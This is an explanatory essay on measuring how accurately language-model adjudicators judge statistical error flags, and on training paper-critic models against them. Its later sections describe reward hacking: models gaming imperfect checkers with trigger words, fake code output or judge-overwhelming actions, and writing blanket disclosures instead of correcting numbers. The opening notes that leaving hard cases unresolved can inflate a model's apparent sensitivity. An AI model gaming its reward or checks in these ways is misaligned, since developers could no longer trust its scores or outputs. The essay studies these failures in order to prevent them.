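This model upholds 83% of real errors, wrongly dismisses 7% and leaves 10% for a person to decide. Excluding the unresolved flags would raise its apparent sensitivity to 93% (480/518), and a model could improve that figure by leaving hard cases unresolved.

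### Estimating how many flags are real errors

Once people have measured an adjudicator's sensitivity and specificity, researchers can use it to estimate how many flags in a new collection are real errors. The share of flags that it upholds is a biased estimate, because the upheld flags include some benign discrepancies and leave out some real errors. If *e* is the true share of real errors, the adjudicator should uphold

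share upheld = sensitivity × e + (1 − specificity) × (1 − e)

Solving for *e* gives the correction:

e = (share upheld + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

Suppose the adjudicator with 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity upholds 800 (40%) of 2,000 flags from another journal. The corrected share of real errors is (.40 + .85 − 1)/(.90 + .85 − 1) = .25/.75, or 33%. About 667 of the 2,000 flags are then real errors, not 800.

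This adjudicator's two kinds of mistake cancel out when 60% of the flags are real errors, which is why it upheld 600 flags in the first collection and the estimated number of real errors was also 600. It upholds too many flags when the percentage is lower and too few when it is higher. Even in a collection with no real errors, it would uphold 15% of the flags.

The corrected figure needs a margin of error that covers uncertainty in the measured sensitivity and specificity as well as in the new flags. If people had measured both on 100 real errors and 100 benign discrepancies, Lee and colleagues' method would give an interval from about 25% to 40%, or roughly 500 to 800 real errors. Running the adjudicator on more flags would hardly narrow this interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity. For a total of 200 human verdicts, Lee and colleagues' rule would assign about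 130 to benign discrepancies and 70 to real errors. Researchers would first need to judge a small pilot sample to learn where to find each kind.

The adjudicator may save little work in estimating a rate. If people judged 200 random flags from the new journal, the margin of error would be about 6.5 percentage points. Using those verdicts to measure the adjudicator's accuracy, then running it on an unlimited number of flags, would reduce the margin only to about 6.3 points. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the adjudicator to help. Lee and colleagues tested seven models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough to beat human votes alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier set of questions. Unlike a sample of human verdicts, an adjudicator still gives a verdict on every flag.

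The correction remains valid when the share of real errors changes in a new collection, but only if the adjudicator's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. This is doubtful for statistical flags, because some benign causes are harder to recognise than others. Suppose the adjudicator dismisses 95% of benign one-tailed tests but only 65% of benign sphericity corrections. Its specificity would be 85% in a validation sample with two benign one-tailed tests for every benign sphericity correction, but 75% in a journal with the opposite mix. If a third of that journal's flags were real errors, the adjudicator would uphold 47% of the flags, and applying the correction with the 85% specificity would give an estimate of 42% real errors instead of 33%.

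For such cases, Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the model's accuracy in each group, correcting each group separately and then combining the results. For flags, the groups could be the ones used for sampling. Each group needs enough human verdicts of its own, so using more groups requires more human verdicts.

### Planting known errors

Researchers can avoid some of the uncertainty about human verdicts by creating the errors themselves. They take a correct result from a published paper, change a number so that the checker flags it, and test whether the adjudicator upholds the flag.

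In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI reviewing systems. The errors ranged from wrong statistics to unsupported causal claims. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. For example, no system noticed that one paper lacked the usual statement that its authors had reported all their measures and exclusions.

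Those omissions matter for an adjudicator because upholding a flag means concluding that there is no valid disclosure. The flag at least indicates what kind of statement to look for, which Litvak's systems had to infer.

Litvak states that the study did not measure false positives. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and caught 71 errors, but nobody knows how many of the other comments were right. Systems that made more comments generally caught more errors, so the ranking may partly reflect how many comments each system made. Pooling the systems' comments also pools their false alarms. A study of adjudicators needs benign flags as well as planted errors. With planted errors alone, it would also fail to measure false positives, and a model that upheld every flag would get a perfect score.

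The planted errors should include some that seem to have an innocent explanation. Swapping two digits, so that t(30) = 2.75, p = .010 becomes t(30) = 2.57, p = .010, creates an error that recalculation alone exposes. The recomputed p-value is about .015, and neither a one-tailed test nor multiplying the p-value gives .010. A harder error keeps t(30) = 2.75 but reports p = .005, the one-tailed value, in a study that used two-tailed tests. If the paper discloses a one-tailed test in another study, the model has to work out that the disclosure doesn't apply to this one. Litvak's first set of errors was too easy for the models and became hard enough only after several rounds of revision.

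Planted errors have other limits. Litvak did not check all 100 by hand, and a language model decided whether each comment matched a planted error, with only a few spot checks. Planted errors also may not resemble the ones authors make. In papers about statistical tests, a number may appear in both the abstract and the results, so changing one copy creates a second contradiction that reveals the error. Litvak published the altered papers, so later models may learn the answers in training. Litvak's reason for publishing them was that others can easily repeat the exercise with new papers.

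### Deleting or changing the disclosure

A test that targets the adjudicator's main task keeps the flag and changes the disclosure. In the earlier memory paper, the flag on Study 1 is benign because the authors explain that they used a one-tailed test. Researchers can edit that explanation while leaving the numbers alone:

| Edit | Correct verdict on the Study 1 flag |
|---|---|
| None | Dismiss |
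| Delete the explanation | Uphold |
| Change "one-tailed" to "two-tailed" | Uphold |
| Make the explanation refer only to a pilot study | Uphold |
| Say the same thing without the words "one-tailed" | Dismiss |
| Delete an unrelated sentence about the participants' ages | Dismiss |

If the model dismisses the flag both with and without the explanation, its verdict doesn't depend on the explanation. The verdict may instead come from an invented reason, a guess based on the halved p-value or recall of the original paper. The last edit in the table, deleting a sentence about ages, is a control. If it also changes the verdict, the model is unstable, and a change after deleting the explanation is weaker evidence that the verdict depended on it.

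Researchers should score the two versions of a paper as a pair. Suppose they take 100 benign flags with valid disclosures and make a second version of each paper without the disclosure. A model that dismisses every flag gets half of the 200 verdicts right but none of the pairs. Another model correctly dismisses 95 flags in the original papers but still dismisses 20 after the deletion. Its overall accuracy is 87.5%, but at least 15 of its 95 correct dismissals did not depend on the disclosure. A model that dismisses flags this way would also dismiss real errors in papers that never had a disclosure.

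Authors may repeat a disclosure in a table note, the supplement or a preregistration, so someone has to read the edited documents to confirm that every mention has been deleted. The authors' procedure was still legitimate, but a reader of the edited paper can't know that, so the correct verdict is the one that the edited documents support. No one seems to have published a test of this kind on statistical flags, although it needs little more than a set of papers with known benign discrepancies.

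### Errors in the human verdicts

Human judges also make mistakes, which limits the score an adjudicator can get. Suppose 600 of 1,000 flags are real errors and the human verdicts are wrong on a random 5% of each kind. The judges will label 590 flags as real errors, including 20 that are benign. Even a perfect adjudicator would then appear to have a sensitivity of 570/590, or 97%, and a specificity of 380/410, or 93%.

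Pleunes found such mistakes in the hand-coded data used to evaluate statcheck. Of the 869 results listed for the 40 articles in the language-model test, 45 had no printed p-value, five were duplicates and one was an *F*-value recorded as a *t*-value. None of these 51 should have been listed as they were. The file also omitted five results that met the inclusion criteria. Removing the 51 entries raised the model's detection rate from 92.6% to 98.4%.

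The higher figure is probably fairer, but Pleunes found the 51 by examining the entries the model had missed. Any ineligible entries the model had found would still be in the file. Correcting a reference only where the model disagrees with it can raise the model's score but seldom lower it, because mistakes shared by the model and the coders go unnoticed. Studies that have an expert review only the disagreements, as *WhoSaidIt* did, run the same risk. Also rechecking a random sample of the verdicts on which the model and the human judges agree would help guard against it.

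Expertise doesn't prevent such mistakes. Brown and Heathers wrongly judged the means from a multi-item scale to be impossible, and discovered their mistake only after they received the data. Two judges reading the same article might both have overlooked the description of the scale, so their agreement would not have exposed the mistake. Brown also told Pleunes that their annotated articles probably contained a couple of false positives "due to exhaustion or the use of multi-item measures". Pleunes therefore reported only how far the annotations and the GRIM script's results overlapped, and did not treat the annotations as a definitive reference.

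A few differing verdicts can change the conclusion of a study. In 2011, Wicherts and colleagues reported that authors who shared their data on request made fewer statistical errors than authors who did not. They had checked the results of 49 papers by hand, and estimated that papers with shared data had 56% fewer inconsistencies (p = .02). Claesen and colleagues reproduced this figure from the original data. Then they repeated the analysis with statcheck's verdicts on the same papers:

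| Verdicts | Coefficient for sharing data | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Hand coding | −0.83 | .02 |
| statcheck | +0.25 | .61 |
| statcheck with the keyword rule for one-tailed tests | +0.45 | .40 |

A negative coefficient means fewer errors in papers with shared data. With statcheck, the estimates changed direction and were no longer statistically significant.

Statcheck and the coders had extracted different sets of results, so Claesen and colleagues also compared the 712 results that both had found. With the hand-coded verdicts, the coefficient was −0.77 (p = .054), close to the original. With statcheck's verdicts, it was +0.41 (p = .43). The sign therefore changed because of the verdicts, although they differed on only 27 of the 712 results. Those 27 came from a handful of papers and involved Huynh-Feldt corrections, one-tailed tests and p-values printed as .000.

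Agreement on 96% of the results was not enough, because the disagreements were concentrated in one of the two groups being compared, papers with shared data and papers without. If statcheck's false alarms had been spread evenly between the groups, they would have made the difference harder to detect but would not have reversed it. The original finding was fragile in any case. Claesen and colleagues analysed 286 newer papers with statcheck, removed the false positives by hand, and found no clear relationship between sharing data and errors (a coefficient of −0.18, p = .43).

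A study that uses an adjudicator to compare groups of papers, such as two journals or two periods, should measure the adjudicator's sensitivity and specificity in each group. An adjudicator that is equally accurate overall in both groups may still dismiss more real errors in one of them, and the comparison would then show a difference that comes from the adjudicator rather than the papers.

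## Using adjudicated flags to train models that criticise research

A critic is a model that reads a research paper and reports the errors it finds. Developers can train one with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and a program gives each attempt a score, called the reward. Training then adjusts the model to produce high-scoring attempts more often. Developers can reward the critic for each reported error that an adjudicator judges to be real.

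Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models for 500 steps with 256 attempts at each, which takes 128,000 verdicts. People can't supply that many. A language model adjudicator can, but its mistakes then affect what the critic learns. No one seems to have trained a critic on adjudicated statcheck or GRIM flags, so the evidence comes from models trained to write code, solve math problems or review papers in general.

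### The reward gap

Suppose the critic earns 1 for every reported flag that the adjudicator upholds and 0 for every one it dismisses. Let *a* be the share of benign flags that the adjudicator upholds and *b* the share of real errors that it dismisses, both of which human checks can estimate. A report of a real error then earns 1 − b on average, and a report of a benign flag earns a. The difference is the reward gap:

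(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

This equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Without an adjudicator, every flag counts, so a = 1, b = 0 and the gap is 0. The critic earns as much for a benign discrepancy as for a real error, and at best it learns to imitate statcheck. The counts from statcheck's validity study give the gap for the keyword rule:

| Adjudicator | a | b | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
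| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Keyword rule, main scoring | 19/26 | 5/34 | .12 |
| Keyword rule, strict scoring | 1/8 | 5/52 | .78 |

The same 12 dismissals give a weak or strong training signal, depending on whether people count sphericity corrections and p-values printed as .000 as errors. The counts are also very small. Even if the flags were independent, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about −.08 to .33 under the main scoring and from .42 to .90 under the strict scoring. Changing one verdict on the eight benign flags in the strict scoring would move its gap by .125.

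Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed how the gap affects GRPO, a common training method that compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above average. If the checker's mistakes are random, the push towards correct answers is proportional to the gap. The model improves when the gap is positive, drifts when it is zero and gets worse when it is negative. They found the same pattern when they trained a small model to write Python programs using deliberately corrupted rewards.

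In this analysis, which assumes unlimited training, random mistakes slow learning without lowering the model's final accuracy. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that random mistakes can also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed. They also report that the two kinds of mistake are not equally harmful. In the Python runs with a gap of .3, the model scored 16.0 when the checker mostly rejected correct programs and 14.6 when it mostly accepted wrong ones, against 20.8 with a clean reward. For a critic, this suggests that upholding benign flags does more damage than dismissing the same share of real errors.

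Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reversed test results at random while a model learned to write short programs. Reversing 30% of them, which leaves a gap of .4, lowered the average score from 89 to about 87. Reversing 40%, which leaves a gap of .2, reduced performance substantially. The keyword rule's gap is smaller than either under the main scoring, at .12, but under the strict scoring it is .78, equivalent to reversing 11% of verdicts. However, Plesner and colleagues drew new random mistakes each time a problem came up, whereas the keyword rule makes the same mistake on the same flag every time.

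### Penalties for false alarms

A critic can still learn to report everything when the gap is positive, because reporting a benign flag earns *a* on average, which is more than the 0 it earns by staying silent. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes the same problem in question answering, where giving mistakes and abstentions the same score encourages guessing.

Developers can subtract a penalty, *c*, for every report that the adjudicator dismisses. Reporting a benign flag then earns *a* − *c*(1 − *a*) on average, which is negative if *c* is above *a*/(1 − *a*). Reporting a real error earns (1 − *b*) − *cb* on average, which is positive if *c* is below (1 − *b*)/*b*. With the keyword rule, the penalty must be between 2.7 and 5.8 under the main scoring, and between 0.14 and 9.4 under the strict scoring. If the reward gap is zero or negative, no penalty satisfies both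 conditions.

Even a flawless check on reported errors may not prevent false alarms. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models to judge whether Python functions were correct. A model received a fixed reward for answering "correct", with no check, but was rewarded for answering "buggy" only if it also gave an input on which the function failed. If the reward for "buggy" was too small, the models could learn to call faulty functions correct. When the expected reward for "buggy" at the start of training was three times the reward for "correct", two models came to call about half of the correct functions buggy.

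The checker had never rewarded those false alarms, because no input makes a correct program fail. Training on faulty programs had made the models more likely to call any program "buggy". With the reward for "correct" doubled, the models recognised correct programs about as often as before training. A critic could likewise start to report errors in sound papers if the reward for finding real errors were too high, even with a perfect adjudicator.

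Models that repair programs show a similar side effect. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained models only on faulty programs, then gave them correct ones to fix. Their smallest model left 30.6% of the correct programs unchanged before training and 19.3% after training with a reward for passing tests. When the reward also covered the share of edited lines that were necessary and the share of faults repaired, the model left 48.0% unchanged and repaired just as many faulty programs.

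*ReCrit* (2026) trains a model to reconsider its own answers to scientific questions. The model gets a reward of 1 for correcting a wrong answer and 0.6 for keeping a right one. The reward is −1 for turning a right answer into a wrong one, but only −0.1 for failing to correct a wrong one, because a heavy penalty there could teach the model to change answers blindly. A model that criticises papers could similarly get a reward for accepting a sound result.

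The closest existing system to a critic trained with an adjudicator is PaperCritic. Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *PaperCritic*, trained it on submissions to a machine-learning conference. One judge model decides whether each criticism rests on correct premises, and another decides whether it threatens a main claim of the paper. A third model compares the criticisms with a reference list. The reward combines precision, the share of criticisms that pass both judges, with recall, the share of reference criticisms that the critic finds. Ryu and colleagues also trained versions with parts of the reward removed or weakened:

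| Reward used in training | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 47.4% | 51.4% |
| Weaker judge of premises | 20.4% | 33.6% |
| No judge of premises | 13.1% | 53.0% |
| No comparison with reference criticisms | 65.0% | 10.3% |

The quality of the judge greatly affected precision. Without a reward for recall, the critic made mostly safe criticisms and missed nearly everything else. The evaluation is not fully independent of the training, because GPT-5.4 labelled the data, judged the premises and graded the results. When Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the full version instead, the figures were almost the same.

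Rewarding a model for precision can discourage changes that reduce the number of false criticisms. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested reviewing systems on papers without planted errors. A more structured prompt reduced GPT-5.5's criticisms of machine-learning papers from 131 to 69, and the false ones from 12 to nine. Because the share of criticisms that were false rose from 9% to 13%, a reward for precision would have fallen. With a fixed penalty for each false criticism, the reward would have risen, before accounting for any valid criticisms lost.

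### Mistakes that a model can exploit

Real errors can earn more reward than benign flags on average even when one kind of benign flag earns more than real errors. Under the main scoring, the keyword rule upheld all 18 benign flags that came from Huynh-Feldt corrections or p-values printed as .000. Reporting one of these would have earned 1.00 on average, compared with .85 for a real error. A critic could therefore earn more by learning to recognise Huynh-Feldt corrections than by learning to recognise errors. It couldn't exploit random adjudication mistakes, because nothing in the paper predicts them. This is a prediction about critics, but Egashira and colleagues have demonstrated the mechanism on arithmetic problems.

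One set of experiments used a checker that accepted any answer containing a chosen word, even if the answer was wrong. When the word was "Certainly", a model learned to open with it and still mostly calculated properly, but its accuracy stopped improving at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for a reward without this flaw. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code-like text with made-up output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%. These percentages come from Gupta and Joshi's review. Wrongly rejecting correct answers did much less harm. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

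The error rate before training was a poor guide to how well the trained models did. In another experiment, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. Accepting them only above the right answer, or only below it, reduced the initial error rate, but the trained models did worse, apparently because they learned to overestimate or underestimate. A low average *a* is therefore not enough to show that an adjudicator is safe to train against.

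Models do not always find such weaknesses. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), incomplete tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) found that faulty checkers did no harm as long as they still ranked better answers above worse ones, as one language-model judge did. In *Gaia2* (2026), however, an AI agent learned to insert increasingly complex code into its actions, which overwhelmed another model judge and led it to accept failures. Adding a style check stopped this.

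Developers can keep a critic's wording from influencing the adjudicator by having the adjudicator judge every flag before training starts and storing the verdicts. This works because Statcheck produces the same flags every time. The critic can still learn which kinds of flag the adjudicator upholds, and a mistaken verdict will produce the same wrong reward whenever the paper comes up again.

A model that writes papers has more opportunities to game its reward than one that criticises them, because it also writes the disclosures that can excuse a flag. If its reward falls with every upheld flag, it may learn to add a blanket statement instead of correcting its numbers. With the keyword rule, a single use of "directional" could excuse many flags. A better adjudicator might still accept "All tests are one-tailed", which covers every result in the paper. No study seems to have tested this prediction.

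One defence is to apply a disclosure to the whole paper, not only to the flagged result. If a paper states that all tests were one-tailed, every exact p-value that the writing model calculated as two-tailed would be wrong, so the statement would create new flags. This works only when the paper reports exact p-values. A vague statement such as "we applied corrections where appropriate" would leave flags unresolved, so the writing model should not get the same reward for an unresolved flag as for a dismissed one.

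Trusted verdicts during training can help too. When a model had settled on a harmless trick, Egashira and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by using a perfect checker at every tenth step. To prevent a collapse, they needed it at every second step. In both cases, the models usually kept the trick but combined it with correct reasoning. Developers should also measure *a* and *b* again on the flags the critic reports late in training, because the adjudicator may be weakest on these.

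### What to do with unresolved flags

An adjudicator that can answer "unresolved" leaves developers to choose a reward for those flags. Take the earlier example of 1,000 flags, in which the model upheld 480 real errors and 20 benign discrepancies, dismissed 38 and 342, and left 60 of each unresolved:

| Treatment of unresolved flags | Average reward for a real error | Average reward for a benign flag | Reward gap |
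|---|---|---|---|
| Pay nothing | .83 | .05 | .78 |
| Drop them from training | .93 | .06 | .87 |
| Pay half | .88 | .12 | .76 |
| Have a person decide correctly | .93 | .05 | .89 |

Giving the critic no reward for criticisms judged uncertain teaches it to avoid ambiguous cases, including those that are real errors. Ryu and colleagues use this rule in PaperCritic, whose judge can rate a criticism's premises as uncertain but gives credit only when it rates them as sound.

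Dropping the ambiguous flags produces nearly as large a gap as using a person's verdicts, but that gap covers only the other 880 flags. The critic gets no direct feedback on ambiguous cases and will probably treat them like the flags they most resemble. If it is also penalised for dismissed reports, reports that can't be resolved become a safe choice. It might then concentrate on papers with missing supplements, where the adjudicator can seldom rule against it.

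Developers can instead set the critic's reward to the adjudicator's estimated probability that the flag is a real error. If the estimate is .5 for every unresolved flag, as in the table, the critic gets the same reward for real and benign ones and can't learn from it to tell them apart. If the estimate averages .8 for the real errors and .2 for the benign discrepancies, the overall reward gap rises from .76 to .84. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on math problems in which a checker with a precision of only 25% to 39% improved training when its verdicts served as weights, but made training worse when it was used to discard answers. Developers would need to test weights for flags against human verdicts, because an overconfident adjudicator would reward false alarms too much.

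Sending unresolved flags to a person is the only one of these treatments that adds information. It is practical if a program stores the verdicts, because 120 human decisions can then be reused throughout training. Gupta and Joshi also report that, in a system where a model graded its own answers, obtaining correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers targeted the problems, but not when they chose them at random. This favours directing most of the human effort to unresolved flags. People still have to check a random sample of dismissed flags, because wrongful dismissals never appear among the unresolved ones.
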